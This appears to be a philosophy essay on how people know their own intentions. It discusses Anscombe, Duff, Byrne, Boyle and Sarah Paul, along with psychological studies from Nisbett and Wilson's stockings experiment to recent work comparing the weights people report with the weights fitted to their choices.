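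Chisholm's objection is strong against Hempel, who promised a translation. But it does not show that jurors cannot know what a man intended, because they can infer his intention without defining it. They can look for the combination of beliefs, desires and intentions that best explains everything he did. Smith's words "Let go, Bert" would be very hard to explain if he had not known that Meehan was on the car. That leaves two possibilities, that he meant to hurt Meehan or that he meant only to get rid of him. The swerving fits both. His return to the scene fits the second a little better, though a man who had meant harm and regretted it might also return. A juror who finds no further evidence should acquit him of murder. Her uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence about ten seconds on one evening, which is a common problem in court, and not from a general barrier between minds.

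This kind of inference also avoids the problem with the argument from analogy, because the juror does not rely on a correlation that she has found only in herself. A Cartesian can accept the inference, because Descartes thought that acts of will move our limbs. If they do, other people can infer them from the movements, even if only the person who wills them can perceive them directly.

### Reading an intention in what someone does

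Duff thinks that we see people's actions, and that dualists and behaviourists are both wrong to assume that we strictly observe only bodies making "colourless movements". They disagree only about whether there is anything more than these movements. If I am in a pub and Ian punches Pat, I see him punch her. I don't infer the punch from the movement of his arm. I would find it very difficult to describe only that movement, and I could hardly work out from such a description what Ian was up to.

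The evidence at Smith's trial supports Duff here. One witness had the impression that somebody inside was using a hand to try to push Meehan away, which already describes an intention. The driver of the third car to be struck could describe only an object hanging below the driver's window. His description is closer to the colourless kind, but he gave it because he had not made out what was happening, and it is not the raw data behind what the other witness saw.

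Duff holds that when an intention is not obvious, we discover it by fitting the action into a larger pattern. Pearl Hyam poured petrol through the letterbox of Mrs Booth, her rival in love, and set light to it, killing Mrs Booth's children. To find out what Hyam was trying to do, we would look at her relations with Mrs Booth and the man concerned, the care she took to avoid detection, and her failure to call the fire brigade. We would also consider what she would have counted as success, and what she would have done on learning that Mrs Booth had moved away. Duff compares this to working out what a difficult book means, which a reader does by turning to the other pages rather than looking for a meaning hidden behind the ink.

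Intentions not yet acted on are harder for Duff, since there is no conduct in which to see them. He compares them to promises, because forming an intention commits a person to a future action. The thought "I will do it" expresses an intention rather than an idle fancy because of its connection with actually doing it, not because of anything in the thought itself. Duff does not deny that people have a special authority about their own intentions. He says that a person knows what she intends in forming the intention and acting on it, not by observing her own mind.

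Duff's case against inference is not decisive. People can recognise a friend by her walk without being able to say what they went by, so our inability to describe the bare movements does not prove that we infer nothing from them. Duff also accepts that jurors must often infer a person's intentions from limited evidence, though he insists that they infer a wider pattern and not a hidden event. On either view, jurors would need some such reasoning to decide what Hyam would have done if Mrs Booth had moved, because nothing Hyam did shows this. The disagreement matters more for Hyam's knowledge of her own intention. If her intention consists partly in what she would have done, she could not discover it just by inspecting what passed through her mind as she lit the petrol.

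Suppose Ruth says she meant to fetch water at noon, but the phone rang and she forgot. She stayed at her desk, so nothing she did confirms this. Alex Rosenberg complains that nobody can publicly observe introspection. But Ruth's flatmate has heard her announce hundreds of other plans and has seen how often she carries them out. That record gives him some reason to believe her about noon, much as we trust a traveller about places we have not seen if she has been right about the ones we have. If Ruth's announcements had no connection with what she did next, he would have no reason to believe her, and might wonder whether she understood the words "meant to". Her reports therefore need some outside check, but each one can have a meaning, and even deserve belief, without being checked itself. The flatmate could infer much less from her record with everyday plans about what she intended during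 ten seconds of panic at the wheel, particularly if she were on trial for murder.

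## Anscombe's shopper and knowledge without observation

Ruth can say that she is on her way to the kitchen without consulting a record of her past announcements, though her flatmate needs one before he can trust what she says about noon. Descartes would say that she perceives her own act of will. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that she does not, because in saying where she is going she is not reporting something she has found.

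In section 32 of *Intention*, Anscombe describes a man who goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man has "butter" on his list but comes home with margarine. He made the mistake in the shop, so he has to go back there to correct it, and changing the word on the list would not help. But if the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in his notebook, and he should change the word to "margarine".

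The shopper's list and the detective's might contain the same words, but the shopper buys things because they are on his list, whereas the detective writes things down because the shopper has bought them. Anscombe adds that it makes no difference whether the shopper wrote his list himself, as an expression of his intention, or got it from his wife, as an order.

A shopper's list and his purchases can differ without any mistake in the shopping. If a man in Oxford puts shark-fishing tackle on his list and comes home without it, his mistake was in drawing up the list. A man who changes his mind in the shop and buys fish instead of meat has made no mistake.

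Anscombe then considers people who say what they are doing as they do it. A man says to himself "Now I press button A" and presses button B. She borrows a remark from Theophrastus to say that "the mistake is in the performance, not in the judgment", so he has not observed himself badly.

Anscombe calls a person's knowledge of their own intentional actions practical knowledge, and adopts Aquinas's description of it as the cause of what it understands. The detective knows about the butter because the man has bought it, whereas the man's knowledge that he is buying butter helps to bring the purchase about. Anscombe complains that modern philosophers recognise only the detective's kind of knowledge, in which the facts come first and the knower's judgment has to fit them.

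She also holds that people know what they are doing without observation. *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’* traces the idea to Wittgenstein's discussion of how people know the arrangement of their limbs. Ruth can ordinarily say that her legs are crossed without looking under the desk, but if they aren't, she has to take it back. If she says she is going to the kitchen and finds she has wandered into the bathroom, however, she can stand by what she said and turn round.

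On this view, Ruth does not know her intention by introspection. Someone who introspects is in the detective's position, and should correct her report if she observes badly. Ruth is attending to the kitchen, and what she knows is primarily about what she is doing. So if a psychologist showed that people are poor observers of their mental images, or of how strongly they feel something, this would show that they do badly in the detective's position, but not that they are bad at knowing their intentions as the shopper does.

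Dardis (2011), in *Conscious Intentions*, reaches a similar conclusion from "direction of fit", an idea John Searle developed from Anscombe's example. A perception is supposed to match the world, while an intention is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Dardis argues that a conscious intention therefore cannot be only a perception, even a perception of one's own intention. Frost (2012) thinks direction of fit is a hopeless idea because it relies on a symmetry between thought and action that does not exist. This criticism does not affect Anscombe's point, since we can identify the man's mistake about the butter without the metaphor.

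Anscombe explains how a statement of intention can be correct even when the action goes wrong, but this does not rule out people sincerely stating intentions they don't have. A woman might announce every January that she intends to learn Greek, but never open a grammar. Perhaps her mistake is in performance, like that of the man who bought margarine. But perhaps she was never settled on learning Greek, and what she said about herself was wrong. Practical knowledge also doesn't cover everything we might ask the shopper. If we ask when he decided on butter, or whether an advertisement made him want it, he is in the detective's position.

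### The carbon copier

Anscombe held that anyone who does something intentionally knows that she is doing it. Donald Davidson's counterexample, which Shepherd and Carter (2022) quote, is a man writing on the top sheet of a stack interleaved with carbon paper. He presses hard because he intends to make ten legible copies, but he has no confidence that the marks are reaching the tenth sheet. If they are, Davidson says, the man is certainly making ten copies intentionally. He therefore seems to be making them intentionally without knowing that he is.

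According to Kirley's *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, philosophers long agreed that such cases were decisive against Anscombe. A newer defence of Anscombe relies on the grammar of "He is making ten copies". A woman can be crossing a road even if a bus is about to stop her from reaching the other side. Perhaps the copier can likewise know that he is making ten copies without knowing that he will end up with ten. If he finds the bottom sheets blank, he can still put in a fresh stack and press harder.

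This defence works well for a copier who can try again, but less well for one who has a single attempt. Someone walking on a treadmill isn't crossing anything, even if she is determined to. If the pen isn't marking the lower sheets and there will be no second stack, it is doubtful that the man is making ten copies, and he can't tell whether he is in this situation. Shepherd and Carter argue that intentional action does not require even practical knowledge, though they consider ways the two might still be closely connected.

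The copier example is a much weaker objection to the claim that people know their intentions. The man knows that he intends to make ten copies, and he is pressing hard because of that intention. He is unsure only whether the tenth copy is coming out. So someone could give up Anscombe's claim about actions and keep the claim about intentions.

Anscombe would have refused this compromise. She called it "a mad account" to say that a person knows only her intention, or perhaps her bodily movement, and learns the rest by observation. Ozaltun also reads her as holding that the agent knows what actually happens. According to *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, readers misunderstand her claim when they set it against the now dominant causal theory of action, which she rejected. But anyone who accepts the compromise has to explain how the copier knows his intention, and can no longer do so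 by saying that he knows what he is doing.

### Inferring an intention from a decision

Sarah Paul (2015) argues in *The transparency of intention* that people can learn what they intend from what they have decided. Suppose Ruth says to herself, "Right, I'll go on Saturday." Paul thinks these words can be the decision itself. She compares deciding to promising, since a promise doesn't exist until someone makes it. Ruth is aware of having decided, so she can conclude that she intends to go.

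Ruth can do this with the same ability to reason about minds that she already uses on other people, so she needs no special inner sense. She has privileged access only because her flatmate can't hear her inner speech. Carruthers also thinks that people know themselves by interpretation, and he doubts that there are any conscious decisions. Sarah Paul defends conscious decisions against him.

If Sarah Paul is right, evidence about introspection matters more than it would on Anscombe's view. Suppose an experiment showed that people often mistake idle remarks in inner speech for decisions. Anscombe could set the result aside because it concerns knowledge by observation, the kind the detective has of what the shopper is doing. Paul could not, because on her view a person who makes that mistake will credit herself with an intention she doesn't have.

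Deciding does not guarantee intending either. According to a handout outlining her view, from a 2015 MIT seminar on self-knowledge, a history of not following through can outweigh a decision as evidence. A smoker who has decided to stop forty times and failed might reasonably wonder, after deciding again, whether he really intends to. People can also use their habits to tell what they intend. A woman who fills a glass at ten every night can say at five to ten that she intends to. But her flatmate knows her habits about as well as she does, so in cases like this she has little advantage over him.

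### Byrne's rule and the runner's shoes

Byrne and Boyle (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, debate whether the transparency method can explain knowledge of intentions. Alex Byrne begins with belief, and treats the step in Evans's example, from "There will be a third world war" to "I believe there will be one", as an inference. This is a very bad argument, since many things are true that a person doesn't believe. But someone who reasons this way will almost always reach a true conclusion, because to reason from a premise she has to believe it. Even if the premise is false and she got it from a fortune-teller, she still believes it.

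Byrne looks for a fact about the world that could play the same part for intention. He first considers the fact that an option is best, but rejects it. A man may know that going to a party is his best option and be too listless to intend to go. Someone mixing a drink may think it makes no difference whether the vodka or the orange juice goes in first, and still know that she intends to start with the vodka. Byrne therefore proposes that people follow the rule "If you will do A, believe that you intend to do A." Ruth thinks about Saturday, concludes that she will go, and infers that she intends to.

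The obvious problem with the rule is that people know they will do many things they don't intend to do. In Michael Bratman's example, a runner intends to run a marathon and expects this to wear down her sneakers. By the rule, she should believe that she intends to wear them down. In a more serious example from Jonathan Bennett, a bomber pilot intends to destroy a factory and confidently expects the raid to kill ten thousand civilians. By the rule, he should believe that he intends to kill them. The direction in *Woollin* might allow a jury to find that he does, but in the ordinary sense he is not settled on their deaths. If the civilians had all left the night before, he would still count the raid as a success.

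Changing the premise to "I will do A intentionally" doesn't help. A man can intend to trip unintentionally, say by walking with his eyes on the sky, and he will know that he has this intention.

Byrne repairs the rule by using Anscombe's distinction between intentions and predictions. A person should not use the rule if she thinks that her belief that she will do A rests on good evidence. The runner believes that she will wear down her sneakers on the evidence that she will wear them for the whole race and that running wears out shoes, so she draws no conclusion about what she intends. Her belief that she will run has no such grounds. She has made up her mind to run, so the rule applies, and she correctly concludes that she intends to run.

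Sarah Paul objects that the runner's evidence about her shoes is her intention to run, together with the fact that running wears them out. To know when not to use the rule, she would already need to know that she intends to run and doesn't intend to ruin her shoes. Byrne can reasonably answer that the runner's evidence can be that she *will run*, which is a fact about the future and not about her mind.

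But she still has to know what each of her beliefs rests on, and this can be hard. A man who takes the bus home every Friday has excellent evidence that he will take it today, and he has also decided to. If he thinks he expects to take it because he always does, he won't recognize that he intends to. To avoid this mistake, he has to know why he believes he will take the bus, and people may be no better at knowing why they believe something than at knowing why they decided something.

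Two of Sarah Paul's other objections are harder to answer. An anxious person may be convinced, without evidence, that she is about to trip and fall, and Byrne's condition doesn't stop her from concluding that she intends to fall. People also often mention their intentions when they are unsure what they will do, as in "I intend to get petrol on the way home, but I might forget". The speaker isn't prepared to say that she will get petrol, so she cannot have started from that premise. These cases suggest that Byrne has described one way of knowing an intention, which works when a person has just made up her mind and expects to succeed.

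### Boyle's reply

In *Transparent Self-Knowledge*, Boyle (2011) replies to Byrne that explaining self-knowledge by inference faces a basic difficulty. A review of Byrne's later book, *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* says the worry is that the inference itself is misguided. For example, the fact that there will be a war is no reason to think that any particular person believes there will be one. A sensible person would see this, so it is hard to see how she could come to know her own mind by reasoning in this way. Byrne answers that the inference can still give knowledge because the resulting beliefs could not easily have been false.

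Boyle prefers what he calls a reflective approach, on which Ruth makes explicit something she was already aware of in thinking about the world as she did. She does not move from a fact about the world to a new fact about herself. Boyle connects this with a distinction between knowing oneself as an agent and knowing oneself as a patient, to whom things happen.

Boyle developed the point about intention in a 2024 book, which Byrne's *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection* (2025) discusses at length. "I will walk to work tomorrow" can express a decision, whereas "I will trip and break my leg tomorrow" is at most a forecast. Boyle argues that we can understand the step from "I will" to "I intend" if "I will" expresses a decision, but that a person who thinks "I will" in this way is already implicitly aware of her intention. If "I will" is only a forecast, it is hard to see why she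 should take the step.

Byrne grants that the two kinds of thought work differently. If he has decided to go shopping, his grounds are that he needs shoes, and he goes on to plan which bus to catch. If he expects to go because his wife will force him to at gunpoint, his grounds are different. But he thinks this shows only that a belief that comes from a decision has different causes and effects from one that comes from evidence, not that he is aware of an intention.

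Byrne is right about this, since a dog that has buried a bone may treat that patch of ground differently from every other without being aware that it remembers anything. But Boyle's challenge still stands, because a person who uses Byrne's rule has to be able to tell her decisions from her forecasts, not just treat them differently. Otherwise she will conclude that she intends to break her leg when she only predicts that she will. Byrne thinks she can tell them apart by considering whether she has evidence, but this fails for the anxious woman who expects to trip.

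### Intentions that people do not carry out

If Ruth says on Monday that she intends to run on Thursday, her flatmate can check whether she does. Psychologists have made similar checks on many people, usually by asking how strongly they intend to do something and later finding out whether they did it. Paschal Sheeran combined the results of such studies in 2002 and, according to McDermott (2016), found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behaviour, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives 0.28, so differences in stated intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

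Such a correlation could arise even if intentions had no effect on behaviour. Someone who ran all last month will probably say she intends to run, and will probably run, but perhaps only out of habit. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, therefore collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control condition. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Prestwich (2015) concludes that intentions do influence behaviour, but that people have less intentional control over what they do than the correlations had suggested.

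McDermott contrasts this result with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau (2012). But Sheeran and Webb cite that study alongside their own in their 2016 review, *The Intention-Behavior Gap*. They add that statistical simulations also indicate that changing people's intentions does not guarantee a change in behaviour.

This gap does not measure how often people are wrong about what they intend. Ruth's statement on Monday is about what she intends that day. To run on Thursday, she must also remember, not change her mind, meet no obstacles and get herself out of the door. If she stays at home, either her statement was false or at least one of these other things went wrong, and her staying at home does not show which.

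The number of people who do what they said they intended to do doesn't show how many really had the intention. Suppose a hundred people say they intend to exercise this week and 42 do. Perhaps 80 of the hundred really had the intention and half of those carried it out, while 2 of the other 20 exercised anyway. Then 58 people failed to exercise, but only 20 had said something false about themselves. Or perhaps only 40 had the intention and all of them carried it out, while 2 of the other 60 exercised anyway. Then 60 had said something false about themselves.

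People also do things they had truthfully said they didn't intend to do. Prestwich describes how Orbell and Sheeran, in 1998, sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. One of the four resulting groups had acted without intending to. Someone might say truthfully on Monday that she has no intention of running this week, then go on Thursday because a friend calls.

There is some evidence that many failures to act come after a real intention. *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* combines 94 tests of a technique in which people plan when, where and how they will act, for example "If it is seven o'clock on Thursday, I will put on my running shoes". These plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.65 standard deviations. The natural explanation is that people often intend to do something but fail to start or get distracted, and that the plan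 helps with this. This is not conclusive, because making a plan might also lead someone who had only been toying with the idea to decide on it.

The correlations support the flatmate's practice of giving Ruth's word considerable weight, since what people say they intend is clearly related to what they do. But they don't show that she knows her intentions better than he could. Showing that would require comparing her statements with the predictions of someone who had watched her just as closely. Even if she were always right about what she intended, her statements might predict her actions less accurately than her flatmate does, because he may be better at foreseeing that it will rain on Thursday and that the rain, which she hates, will put her off.

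Repeated failure to act on a stated intention can still be evidence that the statement was false, if other explanations become less likely. A woman who says every January that she intends to learn Greek might fail one year because she lost her books and the next because she had a baby. But if she has the books and free evenings, remembers in March what she said, and insists that she hasn't changed her mind, her friends have good reason to suspect that she never really intended to learn it.

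## Nisbett and Wilson's experiments on the reasons people give

Someone who says that an advertisement had nothing to do with his buying butter is making a claim about what caused his choice. Psychologists can test such a claim by showing the advertisement to some shoppers and not to others, then comparing what the shoppers buy with what they say influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed many experiments of this sort in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, added several of their own, and concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to the processes behind their judgments and choices.

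### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers showed passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Each of the 52 people said which pair was the best quality and then explained why. Nisbett and Wilson had originally been trying, without success, to sway people by changing how the garments smelled, not to study position.

If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have chosen each pair. People favoured the right-hand end of the row, choosing the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nisbett and Wilson give no figures for the two middle pairs. They also found a position effect with four nightgowns in a study of 378 people, though those nightgowns did differ from one another.

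Nobody mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson thought people look for a plausible reason to like stockings, such as the knit, weave or sheerness. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have had an effect, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard or the interviewer were mad.

A woman who says she chose the right-most pair of stockings because it was sheerer is wrong about the stockings. She may still be right that it looked sheerer to her and that she picked it for that reason. If so, she is unaware only of why it looked sheerer. She also knows which pair she is picking, which Nisbett and Wilson did not test and had no reason to doubt.

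### Maier's two cords

The psychologist Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from the ceiling of a laboratory strewn with poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other. People soon found some solutions, such as lengthening one cord with an extension cord, but Maier kept asking for another. Most people did not think of making a pendulum on their own. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one of the cords swinging as he wandered about the room. They then tied a weight to a cord, typically within 45 seconds, swung it, and caught it while holding the other.

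When Maier asked participants how they had got the idea, they gave answers like "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor said he had thought of swinging across a river and had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the swinging cord.

Some of that third may only have been guessing. Maier had shown that another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, did not help. He gave some people this hint before the useful one, swinging a cord, and all of them said the twirling had helped and the swinging had not. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a bare cord in motion, so people might pick it if they were working out afterwards what had probably given them the idea.

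Nisbett and Wilson accept that the professor pictured monkeys and that the image may have helped him. But they regard it as an intermediate result that reached his consciousness, not as the process that solved the problem. They compare him to an acquaintance who claimed to know how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. The acquaintance said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same, but this did not explain how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

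People can also report an influence that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally lets her baby drown while bathing her. Some students read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how strongly the extract affected students, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the effect.

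### Comparing participants with observers

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people asked whether something influenced their behaviour judge whether that sort of thing would plausibly have had that sort of effect, rather than consulting any memory of how it worked. If so, someone who took no part in an experiment should be able to give the same answers after reading a description of it.

Nisbett tested this with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. The researchers varied whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who had not read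 the file answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

The researchers estimated the real effect of each piece of information by comparing the average ratings of people who received it with those of people who did not. They then correlated the participants' average reports with those effects and with the observers' answers.

| Judgment of the applicant | Participants' reports and observers' answers | Participants' reports and real effects |
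|---|---|---|
| How likeable | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic to clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| How flexible | 0.77 | 0.11 |

For intelligence, the observers did as well as the participants, with a correlation of 0.98 between their answers and the real effects. Nisbett and Wilson had expected both groups to do well here, because everyone knows that good academic results are supposed to indicate intelligence. For the other three judgments, participants and observers mostly agreed and were about equally wrong.

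This comparison tests privileged access, because participants who could tell by introspection what had influenced them should have been more accurate than the observers. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a correct report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the answers of observers who have a general description of the situation. By this standard, even the participants' very accurate reports about intelligence are not evidence of introspection.

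The participants' correct answers about intelligence don't show whether they had introspective access, because a woman who could introspect perfectly would give those answers, and so would an observer with a good theory. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, object that the test is confounded if the similarity between participants and observers is used as evidence that participants lack access. The participants' wrong answers about other judgments are better evidence against access, because someone with full access should not have shared the observers' mistakes. But each correlation covers only five factors, so we shouldn't make much of the difference between −0.31 and 0.14.

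### What Nisbett and Wilson conceded about plans

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often cannot report accurately how a particular stimulus affected a judgment, choice or inference. They also conclude that when people try, they may rely on prior theories about what causes what, and that when people are right, it is because such a theory happened to fit the case, not because they observed the process.

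Nisbett and Wilson say that a person has direct access to "a great storehouse of private knowledge", including what she is attending to and what she is sensing. They say almost all psychologists and philosophers would also credit her with knowledge of her emotions, evaluations and plans that is "at least quantitatively superior to that of observers". They put "knowledge" in quotation marks here, but they rely on the point when they write that a person may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention, and that an observer who doesn't know this may be more likely to misjudge why she acted. Writers nonetheless often cite the paper as evidence that people don't know their own minds, including what they intend.

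Ruth can therefore accept all three of their conclusions and still say that she knows she is going to the kitchen.

Other experiments in their review are harder to reconcile with the concession. In one from 1967, Stuart Valins and Alice Ray led people who were afraid of snakes to believe that their hearts did not speed up when they saw pictures of snakes. These people then went closer to a live boa constrictor than others did, but didn't say they were any less frightened. They may have been less afraid without knowing it, or just as afraid but a little braver.

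In a 1973 experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman, a student working for the researchers argued high-school students out of their opinions on busing pupils to integrate schools. Afterwards, students who had originally favoured busing recalled, on average, having opposed it, even though the researchers had reminded them that their recollections would be checked against their original answers. Although the experiment tested memory of opinions, it gives some reason for caution about a person's report of what she intended last week. It doesn't bear on her report of what she intends now.

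Nisbett and Wilson also argue that plausible guesses feel like observation partly because people rarely find out that they were wrong. For example, an insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well during an especially stressful week, he can say that the stress wore him out. The psychologist Emily Pronin later coined the term "introspection illusion" for people's tendency to trust their own introspection about the sources of their mental states while distrusting other people's.

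### Whether the experiments tested the right thing

The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 to comparing what individuals say with differences between groups. Another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies shows the problem clearly. In it, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to make a certain answer more likely later. For example, "ocean–moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when the researchers asked for a detergent. On average, these pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%.

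Suppose that a hundred students memorise "ocean–moon" and 20 of them say "Tide". About ten of these would have said it anyway. If one of the 20 explains that his mother uses Tide, he may be right, but nobody can tell from the group figures. He can't compare his answer with the one he would have given without seeing the words. Nisbett and Wilson partly anticipate this when they admit that participants may often have been correct in naming some other influence as more important.

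Even allowing for this objection, the students' explanations as a group were incomplete. If the words influenced ten of the 20 students and almost none of the 20 mention them, most of those ten have left out something that made a difference. When the researchers asked specifically about the words, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect, but these reports matched the real effects poorly. For some answers, nobody reported an influence, while for one, 2.4 times as many students reported an influence as were estimated to have been influenced.

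Smith and Miller also reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found what they considered clear evidence that participants had access to their own mental processes. Averages can hide such access. For example, participants might all have understated the effect of the spilled coffee by about the same amount, while those it had put off more still reported a larger effect. Their reports would then be wrong on average but still reflect how much the spill had affected each of them.

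Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report fairly accurately what they are attending to during a task if they simply think aloud as they work. If someone asks them afterwards why they did something, they may have to infer an answer, because they never attended to the cause or have forgotten it. Nisbett and Wilson can reply that they usually asked within seconds or minutes, sooner than most people have to explain themselves. But they also say their studies do not show that people could *never* be accurate, for instance if someone trained them to attend to the process and then interrupted them in the middle of it.

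Thinking aloud would probably not have helped much with the stockings. A shopper might have said "this one feels smoother", which would have accurately recorded her thoughts but still not mentioned position. Thinking aloud would help more with intentions, because a person can say "I'll take this one" as she thinks it.

Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in a 2014 review that much of the evidence for unconscious influences on decisions comes from weak tests of awareness, such as tests that ask about something other than what the person used to decide. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people may have chosen stockings the way they usually shop, by looking around and holding off from the garments they saw first. Suppose a woman looks at the pairs from left to right and keeps the latest one unless an earlier one was better. Since the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the right. She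 never thought about position, so she reasonably says no when the interviewer asks about it. It would have been better to ask how she compared the pairs.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics about introspection have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself. Introspection might reveal how a woman went about choosing without revealing what started or biased the process. This is a fair defence, but it concedes much to Nisbett and Wilson. When we ask someone why she chose the right-hand pair, we usually want to know what made the difference, and on this view she may not be able to find that out by introspection.

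Nisbett and Wilson themselves raise the simpler worry that some people may have suspected that position mattered but denied it to avoid looking silly.

Claire Petitmengin and colleagues accepted in 2013 that people are usually unaware of how they decide, but argued that they can become aware of it with help. An interviewer guided people in describing in detail how they had just chosen between two faces. They then became much better at noticing when the experimenters had secretly swapped the face they chose for the one they rejected. People often miss such swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness. The interviews certainly helped people remember which face they had chosen, but it is less clear that they revealed the reasons for the choice. A person who has just described a face at length will find it easier to spot a different one, even if her explanation of why she liked it was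 false.

### Comparing reported weights with fitted weights

The stockings experiment is an awkward test because there was no good reason to prefer any of the pairs. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, studied choices in which people had plenty of information on which to base a preference. In two studies, people made 100 choices, each between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as its size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. In another study, people chose between real films, and had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. They were told to pay attention to how they chose, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they said how much they had cared about each feature.

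To check these reports, the researchers needed to estimate how much each feature had actually influenced each person, which they did by fitting weights to her choices. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two homes that differ only in size and kitchen, each scored from 0 to 1. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen. Home B scores 0.4 and 0.8. If Ruth gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchens a weight of 0.20, the value of each home to her is:

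A: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.2) = 0.715

B: (0.75 × 0.4) + (0.20 × 0.8) = 0.46

People don't always choose the option they value more, so the model turns the difference in value into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(0.715 − 0.46)))

k measures how consistently she follows her values. If k is 4, she has about a 74% chance of choosing A. If her weights were reversed, with 0.20 for size and 0.75 for kitchens, A would be worth 0.33 and B 0.68, and her chance of choosing A would be about 20%. So her choosing A is evidence that she cares more about size.

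One choice is weak evidence. Suppose she next chooses a home that scores 0.6 for size and 0.9 for its kitchen over one that scores 0.8 and 0.3. The probability of this choice is about 47% if she cares mostly about size and 84% if she cares mostly about kitchens. Multiplying the probabilities for the two choices gives about 0.35 for the size weights and 0.17 for the kitchen weights, so the size weights still explain her choices about twice as well. With 100 choices, a computer can search all the possible weights and values of k for those that best explain her choices.

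Morris and colleagues also allowed for people who use shortcuts, such as deciding by one feature alone, counting every feature they care about equally, or noting only which home is better on each feature. Only about 40% of the participants added up graded weights as in Ruth's example, which earlier researchers had assumed everyone does. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated choosers with known weights, they recovered those weights almost perfectly.

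They then compared the fitted weights with the reported ones. Suppose Ruth's fitted weights for three features are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and she reports 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The correlation is 0.97. It would still be 0.97 if she halved all her reported weights, because a correlation shows whether she has the pattern right but not whether she overstates or understates every weight. So the researchers also measured the average gap between reported and fitted weights. The gap was 0.12 or 0.13 for homes and 0.21 for films, on a scale from −1 to 1.

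The average correlation was 0.80 among 237 people in the first study of homes, 0.86 among 251 in the second, and 0.57 among 235 who chose between films. These figures are high partly because many people, including about half of those choosing homes, used a single feature and only had to say which one. Without those people, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44, and only three guessed as high as 0.80.

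People were worse at identifying which shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% described their whole method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured explained much of the variation. People who thought of themselves as insightful were no more accurate than anyone else.

Nisbett and Wilson had discussed older studies of this type, in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had some idea of the weights they gave to test scores or earnings. They suspected that these people were just repeating what they had learned in training, and said that researchers should check whether someone could predict the weights equally well without introspecting. Morris and colleagues ran such a check. They paired new participants with the original choosers, showed them every choice, and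 paid them more for reporting the chooser's weights more accurately. These observers did worse than the choosers, even though they had far more information than the observers who had only read a description of the job applicant. Their average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the choosers'.

The choosers therefore knew something that the observers didn't, though they may not have learned it through introspection. A woman might remember that she hated living in a small flat and infer that size must have mattered to her. But if choosers were relying on such memories, we would expect people with more experience of choosing homes or films to be more accurate, and they weren't. Carruthers could explain the choosers' knowledge another way. If a chooser says to herself "too much traffic" as she rejects a home, she can interpret her inner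 speech later, while the observer sees only which button she pressed. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) report that large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can also accurately describe quantitative features of their own decision processes.

Some choosers may have known how much weight they gave each feature because they had decided on it. Someone who thinks on the fifth trial "I'll just take the bigger one", and sticks to it, has adopted a plan for the remaining trials. When she later says that only size mattered, she is reporting that plan, and Nisbett and Wilson never denied that she could know it. This explanation is less convincing for people who considered several features, since few of them can have decided in advance exactly how much a better kitchen was worth.

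These results don't show that Nisbett and Wilson were wrong about stockings. They expected people to be accurate in conditions like these, where the features of the homes were laid out in a table and each was an obvious reason for liking or disliking a home. Position on the screen was not one of the nine features, so participants didn't have to report its weight. A woman could report the weight she gave to kitchens almost perfectly and still not know that, between two equally good homes, she tended to choose the one on the right. Psychologists often presume that people are unaware of biases like the one towards the right-hand pair of stockings, but Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues point out in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* that surprisingly few have tested this directly.

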